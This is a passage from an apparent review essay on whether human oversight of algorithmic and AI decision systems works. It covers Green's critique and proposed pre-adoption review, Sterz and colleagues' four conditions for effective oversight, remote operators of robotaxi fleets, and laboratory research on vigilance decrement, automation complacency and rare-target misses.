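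*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in which Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked Germans about decisions in public administration. Participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers overall. They considered it more legitimate when it supported a human decision than when it replaced one, and consistently considered fully automatic decisions illegitimate. In-Mind concludes that there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks.

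People also accept an algorithm more readily when they have a little control over it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants, whose pay depended on accuracy, chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference, which suggests that they cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

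But the participants who could adjust the model also forecast better, because the model was better than they were and being able to adjust it made them more willing to use it. So reassurance is not harmful in itself. If people avoid a good system out of suspicion, giving them an almost powerless role might even improve outcomes. The critics' argument holds only if the system is also worse than people believe.

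Direct replications published in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find for either experiment. The nearest recent work is *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). Its title indicates that the effect of feedback depends on the kind of task, and giving a system feedback is different from having the power to overrule it. None of this research followed a public agency as it decided whether to adopt a system. It therefore shows that promising human involvement changes attitudes, but doesn't establish that it changes what governments buy.

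### From reassurance to adoption

Court rulings come closer to showing that human oversight is mostly symbolic. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but it allowed the scores provided that judges used their discretion and saw a list of the concerns about COMPAS. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

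Green finds this circular because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not. The court's rule may be less contradictory than Green suggests, since a score could inform a close decision without settling it. Still, the court answered doubts about the program by pointing to the judge's role, without evidence that judges could correct the program's errors. Austria's public employment service similarly defended an algorithm that informed decisions about help for job seekers. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics pointed to its limitations, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review.

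If the promise of oversight persuades people to accept a system, the harm it does with an overseer should also be compared with the harm that would occur if they rejected it. In a hypothetical case, a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people a year. A new system would wrongly refuse 130 by itself and 120 with a caseworker checking it. The caseworker's oversight has a real effect, because it reduces wrongful refusals by 10 a year. But if the city council approves the system only because a caseworker will check it, the office will wrongly refuse 20 more people a year than if the council had rejected the system.

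### Making agencies prove it first

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the main check to before an agency adopts a system. He does not want to ban algorithms altogether or let them run without humans.

The agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be out of bounds however accurate the system was, and Green cites campaigns to ban facial recognition and predictive policing. For anything else, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far rigorous tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate and fair. Green combines the two as follows:

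| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely by itself | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that they can. Developers would run quick laboratory experiments with laypeople to find problems and try remedies, then test the arrangement with the officials who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Everyone would assume that the proposed oversight does not work until someone shows that it does.

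The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and has to respond to comments.

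Like Green, Laux looks to institutions, and he recommends designing them on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. His principles include collective decisions, limited terms for overseers and the chance to challenge a decision in court.

The burden of proof is the best part of Green's proposal, because it requires someone to measure whether the overseer helps. The public approval is less certain to work. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge, and a council that approves every report would provide only symbolic oversight. He found no policy that required testing people and algorithms together before adoption, so in 2022 his alternative had no better record of preventing harm than the oversight he criticised.

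### Lay participants and untried designs

Many of the experiments behind Green's argument asked laypeople to judge recommendations in an unfamiliar task, which poorly represents how a caseworker with ten years' experience works. Green argues that lay experiments can still reveal some of the ways experts behave, though he would not let an agency adopt a system based on them alone. His examples also include police and judges, who were professionals doing their own jobs.

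People with some training also have trouble when automated predictions are wrong. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely using AI predictions. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but it fell sharply when the predictions were wrong. With only 12 licensed nurses, the study is mainly evidence about students.

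The Allegheny study, in which screeners caught many wrong scores, is the clearest evidence against Green. He acknowledges it in half a sentence and contrasts it with one in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. He explains how he chose his 41 policies but not how he chose the research on human performance, so his claim that the "vast majority" of it supports him is hard to check. Laux, who largely agrees with him, notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases.

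Green calls it an open empirical question whether better designs could succeed where current ones fail, and he expects some improvement. He mentions cognitive forcing, which makes people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. But he gives three reasons to doubt that design and training could solve the whole problem.

Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, which builds on Bainbridge's point about the difficulty of checking a system that does the job better. This applies less to overseers who have information of their own, such as the Allegheny screeners. He also argues that oversight policies call for both consistent rules and individual discretion, which conflict. They do, but public offices have long combined rules with exceptions and appeals, so the conflict makes oversight difficult to design rather than impossible. Finally, Green argues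 that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to systems that are unjust however accurate they are. This is an objection to the systems themselves, and it would apply to any measure that made them work better.

The evidence favours the critics where a law adds a reviewer without giving that person independent information or testing whether they can do the job. It does not show that most oversight is symbolic. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign real cases in many workplaces to either a system alone or the same system with its usual overseer, and find about as much harm in both groups.

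## The case that it depends on conditions that can be checked

Some researchers think there is no general answer to whether human oversight works. In their view, it depends on the overseer, the system and the workplace, and inspecting these can show where oversight has a chance of working. Sterz and colleagues, who hold this view, ask critics not to dismiss oversight, and legislators not to rely on it, until someone has worked out what makes it effective.

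### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues argue that people can reliably avert a risk only if they have some action that would avert it, know about the risk and the action, are able to carry the action out, and want to. On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

Causal power means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. How much power an overseer needs depends on the job. A factory robot might need a stop button, but an overseer of software that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Someone who can only watch doesn't meet the condition, and neither does someone who has only "pseudo-options", controls that seem to influence the system but make no relevant difference. The disconnected stop button on the robot arm is a pseudo-option, and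 so is a complaints form that nobody reads. A control that works but is unattractive to use is still real, such as a button that stops a whole production line, even if a worker may hesitate to press it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each control would do. The knowledge need not be perfect. The operators at Three Mile Island had causal power over the pumps but lacked epistemic access because they could not see the water level. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act covers the system's output but never mentions its input. The input can matter just as much, as it did for the Allegheny screeners.

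Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through. Drugs, a seizure or severe lack of sleep can take it away. A job can also do so if it is dull enough that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of driverless vehicles. An employer therefore cannot ensure self-control just by hiring disciplined people.

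Overseers have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings of applicants of color may meet the other three conditions, but makes outcomes worse. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. A manager who must check hiring software for unfairness but also invite only the best candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Overseers who must file a report after every override may also let through outputs they believe are wrong if they doubt they could justify the change.

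Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This helps explain why the blame was misplaced in the cases Elish collected. A worker who could not have known about a failure, or could not have prevented it, was not responsible for it, and their oversight could not have been effective against it. Legal responsibility may follow different rules.

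The main weakness is that the conditions rely on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness on the grounds that different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they leave open how much is enough. But if an overseer misses a fault, anyone can say afterwards that the overseer's knowledge must have been insufficient. The conditions can be used to make predictions only if someone sets a threshold for the particular job beforehand. Some versions make thresholds easier to set. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a proposal for medical AI whose four conditions are knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and practical ability to intervene. A hospital can measure the time a doctor has for each scan more easily than the doctor's self-control.

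### Three aims and three layers

Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how far it reduces harm, build on these conditions and describe three ways to achieve that reduction, in increasing order of difficulty:

- In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- In error detection, the person recognises that the system is behaving inadequately and decides whether to override it.
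- In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves sound ones alone, up to the point where the two together perform better than either would alone.

A driver who can take the wheel when the car sounds an alert may still be poor at detecting problems that trigger no alert because the car's software has missed them.

They also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or halts individual outputs as they appear. In the systemic layer, people review many cases over a long period, which can lead to retraining. In the compliance layer, someone enforces laws and contracts, like a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order that a model be retrained. In Allegheny County, people in the real-time layer caught many wrong scores, but those in the systemic layer missed the broken database queries behind them.

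Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, listing who makes which decisions revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. An organisation can find this kind of fault on paper before anyone gets hurt. The exercise tested whether the template was practical, but did not measure whether it improved oversight.

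### Two benchmarks for success

"Less harm" also has to be measured against something. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest two possible benchmarks in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Oversight could count as successful if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone.

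An arrangement can pass one and fail the other, as these invented numbers of correct decisions out of 100 show:

| Case | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Machine benchmark | Person benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine | 80 | 95 | 90 | Fails | Passes |
| Faulty machine | 80 | 50 | 70 | Passes | Fails |
| Different strengths | 80 | 85 | 90 | Passes | Passes |

With the accurate machine, the person overrides more good outputs than bad ones. With the faulty machine, the person catches many errors but also accepts some that they would not have made alone. Schlicker and colleagues found this second pattern when doctors used a failing AI to help classify heart sounds.

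The right benchmark depends on the decision. A hospital that already uses the machine and is deciding whether to pay for a reviewer needs the machine benchmark, while one that has doctors and is deciding whether to buy the machine needs the person benchmark. In the hypothetical benefits office, a caseworker improved on the new system's results, but the two together did worse than staff had done before, so the office passes the machine benchmark but fails the person benchmark.

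Real results are mixed in the same way. According to In-Mind, people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone, but they may do slightly better than people alone where the AI is better than human experts. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on how companies can deploy AI agents reliably, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the person is the better of the two, the combination can do worse than the person and still do better than the machine, so this finding does not show that oversight is symbolic.

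Counting correct decisions can also mislead, because some errors do far more harm than others. A reviewer who catches one fatal error but wrongly changes four correct outputs, with trivial consequences, saves a life but fails the machine benchmark on accuracy. Weighting each error by its harm turns the machine benchmark into the test for operative oversight, H₁ < H₀.

### One person and forty driverless cars

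Remote supervision of driverless vehicles is a hard case for the four conditions. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe a person who oversees a fleet remotely without watching it continuously. A vehicle sends a request when it meets a critical situation, but it makes any decision that cannot wait. The overseer is mostly limited to changing the route, calling for help or putting the vehicle into a safe state, if one exists. Stopping is probably safe in a quiet side street but may not be in a tunnel.

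Waymo, the American robotaxi company, works in a similar way. Its *Advice, not control: the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

Waymo's remote agents have limited causal power. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, Waymo says they give advice that the driving software can "use or reject". Giving advice is real power over a stuck car if the software usually follows it, but a pseudo-option if the software usually ignores it. It doesn't help when a moving car is about to hit someone. Tesla gives its remote staff more power. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, they may drive a car directly at up to ten miles per hour as a last resort. But a remote driver sees less than a person in the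 car, and sees it late because of network delay, so limited epistemic access makes the extra causal power less useful.

Epistemic access is the most doubtful condition. If agents learn of a problem only when the vehicle sends a request, they cannot correct a mistake the software has not detected. Even after a request, they have to understand a street they were not watching a moment earlier. Langer and colleagues recommend showing agents, before the takeover, the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and some possible actions.

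Working by request avoids the dull watching that worried Sterz and colleagues, but interruptions create a different problem for self-control, because the overseer has to drop one task for another and the workload can jump. If 140 cars needed help at once and 70 agents each handled one, half the cars would have to wait. Waymo tests its agents for drugs and reviews their driving histories. These checks cover part of self-control and competence but little about intentions on the job. Intentions could suffer if, for example, an employer paid agents by the number of requests they closed.

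Such an arrangement may therefore provide real oversight when a car detects that it is stuck, but almost none in a sudden collision. To check this, an inspector would need to know how often cars request help, how long they wait, how often the advice is wrong and whether the software follows it. Outsiders cannot get all of this information. When Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026, Tesla refused to say how often its staff take control, citing trade secrets. His office found that network delays differed between companies, which seem to decide for themselves how much delay is dangerous. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this.

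The number of vehicles per operator is easier to obtain but hard to interpret, because a higher number may mean that the cars need less help or that each car gets less. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide went from 10 vehicles per operator to 40 in about a year, while in Saudi Arabia it had one operator for every three cars.

### The objection that conditions can hold only on paper

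An organisation could document all four conditions and still have oversight that fails. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a hypothetical checklist for auditors under the AI Act. The items are that the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, that the overseer has been trained, and that there is a stop button. A system with a disconnected button would pass unless the auditor tested the button.

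The alternative is to test how well overseers perform. They would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and chose the right outputs to override. This takes money and specialists, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. People also disagree about whether some outputs are wrong, such as those that may be unfair. The paper suggests a compromise in which auditors start with a checklist and run a test if the results are unclear.

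However, a checklist is better at rejecting an arrangement than at approving one. An overseer with no working control cannot intervene, so an experiment would waste money. Meeting every condition on the checklist doesn't show that the overseer catches the system's errors, so an arrangement that passes is worth testing when the stakes are high.

In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) would use people as monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the given case. For AI agents, *READY or Not* similarly treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. This answers the objection, but it brings the conditional view close to Green's, since he also wants evidence before an agency adopts a system. The remaining difference is mostly in expectations. Green doubts that design and training can solve the whole problem, while Sterz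 and colleagues are more hopeful.

### What the three positions disagree about

Defenders, critics and those who say it depends mostly disagree about five questions of fact:

- Can people keep paying attention when failures are rare?
- When a failure comes, can they recognise it as one?
- Do displays and alarms show them what they need to know?
- Can they intervene before the harm is done?
- Do they have the authority to disagree with the system, and enough time to use it?

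Oversight can be weak even when the answers to all five questions are decent. Suppose catching a fault requires success on every question, an overseer succeeds on each one 80% of the time, and the failures are independent. The overseer then prevents the harm from only about 33% of faults, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A defender citing the 80% and a critic citing the 33% could therefore both be right about the same workplace. The conditional view also claims that an inspector can tell good arrangements from bad ones by checking the conditions. It would be wrong if overseers who met all four conditions, by thresholds set in advance, prevented no more harm than overseers who did not.

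## Can people keep watching for rare failures?

An overseer has to be paying attention when a fault appears, and a good automated system can run for weeks between faults. Research on whether people can keep watching for rare signals began with British airborne radar operators in the Second World War, who watched their screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory.

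### Mackworth's clock test

In an experiment published in 1948, Mackworth had participants watch a blank clock face for two hours at a time. Its single hand moved in small equal steps, and they had to report its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly until the end. Psychologists now call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

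*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared each hour. Participants caught fewer signals over time, but they did not stop noticing them. In one laboratory, they caught about 85% of the signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, they started at around 70% and finished slightly above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

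Across many kinds of task, the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. An employer would therefore gain little by cutting a watch from eight hours to four.

Mackworth found that several things reduced or removed the decline in detection during a watch, including a telephone call in the middle, a half-hour rest, and feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes also worked well. Such breaks take little time, so they are a practical option for designers of monitoring jobs, who can't rely on reminders to stay alert.

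### Seeing less or reporting less

When an observer catches fewer signals, there are at least two possible reasons. The observer may have become worse at telling signals from normal events, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or the observer may see just as well but want more evidence before reporting anything, which they call a stricter criterion. False alarms help to tell the two apart. The usual measure of sensitivity is

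d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. These invented figures show how the same fall in hits can have either cause:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 66% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 66% | 5% | 2.1 |

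The remedy depends on why people miss failures. Their criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they report a failure, depends partly on what they expect and what happens to them when they are wrong, so an employer could loosen it by changing either. People whose sensitivity has fallen, meaning they have become worse at telling failures from normal operation, probably need a rest or a clearer display.

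Until about 1980, most experiments suggested that people missed more signals over time because their criterion for reporting one changed. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments in 1977 and found that people consistently came to require stronger evidence before reporting a signal. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from noise, usually stayed the same, and when it fell, it fell by about 20%.

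In a 1995 meta-analysis, Judi See and colleagues concluded instead that people do become worse at telling signals from normal events as a watch goes on, and in many more kinds of task than earlier reviewers had thought. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first and divided the result by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions.

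The size of the loss depended on the pace of the task. When people had to compare each event with one they remembered, for example to notice that a tone was slightly louder than usual, See and colleagues estimated almost no loss at five events a minute and a loss of about 1.0 at 60 a minute. In some other tasks, a faster pace made the loss slightly smaller. A reviewer who checks 200 loan decisions in an eight-hour day sees one about every two and a half minutes, which is far slower than the pace of any of these tasks.

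Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is a statistical artefact. In many modern experiments, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become stricter, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, so the data look like the last row of the table. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures, and for one group they included words for creatures without four legs as tempting wrong answers. When they analysed only the real targets and the tempting words, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Skinner, Cook and colleagues take the same position in a 2026 conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

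Klein and Feltmate think Thomson and colleagues ignored too much of the older research to be justified in rejecting losses of sensitivity altogether. They also describe a third possibility, that people sometimes stop paying attention for a while. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence for all three. But when other researchers applied the same method to a large set of existing data, they found lapses of attention instead of a loss of sensitivity. Lapses would be the worst of the three for oversight, because a person who isn't paying attention misses obvious faults as well as subtle ones.

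### Too little stimulation or too much work

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Grier and colleagues (2003) describe the traditional view, in which watching is tedious but undemanding and people become less alert because they have too little to do. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews (2008) argue instead that watching is hard, stressful mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention.

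There is good evidence for the second view. People who have just finished a vigilance task rate its mental workload as high, and their stress hormone levels rise. In many experiments, events come at regular intervals, so participants can rest briefly between them. Participants performed worse when researchers removed these rests by making the timing irregular. Drivers who monitored a simulated partially automated car for 40 minutes also missed more hazards as time went on, and they did worse when the monitoring was more demanding.

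Hard work can't be the whole explanation, though, because complicated displays don't always make the decrement worse. In the 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decrement, although people missed signals throughout. Another experimenter used three displays and found a decline from the first signal. Training may explain some of the disagreement. In one experiment, people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it took almost no effort, and their performance then stayed stable for the whole session.

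Expectations also matter. Participants often overestimate at first how many signals there will be, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that this accounted for much of the stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate believe that several causes usually operate together, in proportions that vary with the task. This is plausible but gives an employer little guidance, because watchers who have too little to do need more work and those who are exhausted need less.

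### Complacency when there is other work to do

Most overseers have other work to do while they monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how this affects monitoring. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one.

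*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in more detail in a report on 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability. When it caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press the right key.

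Both groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with the variable system were catching more than 80% of the failures, while the detection rate of people with the constant system stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The people with the constant system then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for reduced checking of a system that has been reliable. In this experiment, though, consistency seems to have mattered more than reliability. People whose system had a constant level of reliability checked it just as poorly when it missed seven malfunctions in 16 as when it missed two. There were only 24 participants across all the groups, so the researchers could easily have overlooked a real difference between the two levels. Still, the result suggests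 that people can become complacent about an unreliable system too.

Complacency can remain hidden for a long time. Suppose the automation catches 87.5% of faults. A complacent overseer who catches 40% of the rest raises the total to 92.5%, compared with 97.5% for an attentive overseer who catches 80% of the rest. A manager might never notice the difference. But if the automation fails completely, the complacent overseer catches 40% of faults instead of 80%.

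The missed failures depended on the extra tasks. When monitoring the gauges was the only task in the 1993 study, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. Steering and fuel management needed constant attention, while the gauges usually needed none, so people had good reason to look at them less. An employer who gives a bored overseer paperwork to relieve the boredom may therefore draw their attention away from the system they oversee.

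"Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for this, because the researchers in the 1992 study told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, although they also warned them that the automation could fail. People who look at the gauges less often under these instructions are doing roughly what they were told. Still, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both beginners and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

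### Rare targets

In both of these simulator experiments, the automation failed at least twice every ten minutes, which would be unacceptable in a real aircraft. Experiments on visual search come closer to the rarity of real faults. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, were interested in jobs such as looking for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. They asked people to find an object among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures and varied how often it was there. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people in that study missed the object 7% of the time when half the images contained it and 30% of the time when 1% did.

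People can miss targets because they are rare, even when they have only just started watching. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it differs from the vigilance decrement, which is a decline in detection over the course of a watch.

Professionals are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of this effect in radiologists and American airport screeners. Drivers, too, are more likely to miss a road hazard when hazards are rare.

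*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these very rare items, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Even so, the result suggests that an overseer could have a good overall hit rate, because most errors are familiar, and still miss nearly all the unusual ones.

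Researchers mostly attribute the effect to people needing stronger evidence before they report a target. People also give up searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Some misses are slips of the hand, since people often corrected their last answer when given the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links the effect to lapses of attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images.

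Mackworth found that feedback helped people on a long watch, but in visual search, accurate feedback after every image can worsen the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that the feedback repeatedly confirms that there was nothing to find. In several recent experiments, including one in which novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells, people needed more evidence before reporting a target when they received feedback, but not when they received none. Few overseers learn promptly whether each approval was right, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect for them. However, overseers can also notice that nobody complains, which might affect them in the same way as formal feedback.

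The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and giving feedback during them, but this also increased false alarms.

### One error in 10,000

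Suppose a system gets one output in 10,000 wrong and a reviewer checks 200 a day. On average, the reviewer will see a wrong output once every 50 working days, or about five times a year. If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in 50 days is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, and the chance of seeing none in 100 days is about 14%. A new reviewer could therefore work for 20 weeks without seeing an error and learn to expect that every output should be approved.

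The reviewer also gets almost no practice at catching errors. At a hit rate of 70%, as in the search experiment with targets in 1% of images, the reviewer would catch an error about every 71 working days. At 27%, as for the rarest items in the baggage game, the reviewer would catch one about every 185 working days. Starting out on a system with more errors might help, because people who train with frequent signals later detect more than people who train with rare ones, even when signals become rare for both groups.

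When failures are rare, it partly makes sense for reviewers to become stricter about which outputs they stop. Let C again be the harm from a wrong output that goes through and D the harm from stopping a sound one, and assume that every catch leads to a successful intervention. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1% prevents an average harm of 0.7C per 10,000 outputs but wrongly stops about 100 sound ones, adding 100D. The oversight lowers total harm only if C is more than about 143 times D.

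If the reviewer becomes stricter, so that the hit rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the reviewer prevents 0.5C and adds only 10D. The oversight is then operative as soon as C is more than 20 times D. The looser criterion is better only if C is more than 450 times D, which is probably true of a missed bomb and probably untrue of a wrongly approved expense claim. A lower hit rate is therefore not always a failure of oversight, but the criterion should be chosen by someone who has thought about C and D, not by a reviewer who has drifted into it.

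The employer would need four years to see how this reviewer handles even 20 real errors. Until then, someone who checks every output carefully will have a very similar record to someone who just clicks "approve" 200 times a day.

### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

Critics such as the psychologist Peter Hancock argue that laboratory tasks produce the vigilance decrement, and that there is less evidence of it in real workplaces. A participant in a clock test watches something meaningless for an experimenter, with nothing at stake and no freedom to stretch or chat, so we would expect them to lose interest.

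Researchers have also changed the task to suit their methods. Signal detection theory requires some false alarms, and people watching for rare signals raise very few. Harold Jerison, who ran many of the early experiments, recalled that the psychologist Donald Norman had advised him to alter the experiment so that people would raise more false alarms. Jerison feared that this might remove what made it a test of sustained attention. Klein and Feltmate recognise the same tension throughout the field and recommend a variety of methods.

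Some experiments with trained pilots and airport screeners support the critics, because the decrement was much smaller than usual or absent. But the radar operators were also trained, and their failures were discovered on real patrols, before anyone had designed a laboratory task. Later research is not all artificial either. By Swets's count, about half of the 30 or so studies that applied signal detection theory to vigilance between 1970 and 1977 were industrial.

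*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates in real jobs as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. We can't tell from these rates alone how much rarity contributes, because some tumours and weapons are just hard to see. Finding out would require a comparison in which the same people looked for the same things when they were common.

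Laboratory experiments probably overstate how much performance declines during a watch, because real overseers can take a phone call or get up and walk around, and similar breaks restored performance in Mackworth's experiments. But the experiments probably understate the effect of rarity, because hardly any run long enough to present one fault in 10,000. Even thirty signals an hour is far more than most people see when they watch a reliable machine.

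The evidence suggests that people's ability to keep watching for failures depends on the conditions. People can watch well for short periods with breaks, when monitoring is their only task and faults are fairly common. Bainbridge was too pessimistic in treating sustained monitoring as impossible, since even the worst of the three laboratory curves ended above 50%, and an overseer who catches half the faults may prevent much harm. The critics have the better case when the overseer has other work to do and the system almost never fails.

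A field experiment could settle much of this by hiding known errors among real cases, as airport security already does by projecting fake threats into X-ray images. But adding hidden errors makes errors more common, which changes the reviewer's job. If one case in 1,000 contained a hidden error, the reviewer of the system that errs once in 10,000 cases would see 11 times as many errors as before. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving each of 1,000 experienced reviewers a single hidden error at a random moment within 50 working days. Errors would then be only twice as common as usual, and researchers could still estimate the share of hidden errors that reviewers catch to within about three percentage points.

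Other groups could receive more frequent errors, scheduled breaks or additional tasks. If reviewers caught about the same share of errors late in a watch as early, and about the same share whether errors were rare or common, defenders of oversight would be right about attention and the laboratory effects would matter little in practice. If reviewers caught almost no rare errors whatever the schedule, the critics would be right about every system reliable enough that people want to leave it unattended.

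## Can people tell when the system is wrong?

An overseer who is paying full attention still has to judge whether the output is right. A radiologist can study a scan carefully and agree with a wrong suggestion, and a clerk can read a whole file and approve a wrong refusal. Breaks and shorter shifts would not prevent these two mistakes, because both people were already paying attention.

### Automation bias

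Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), they put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Both groups could see the instruments, which were always right.

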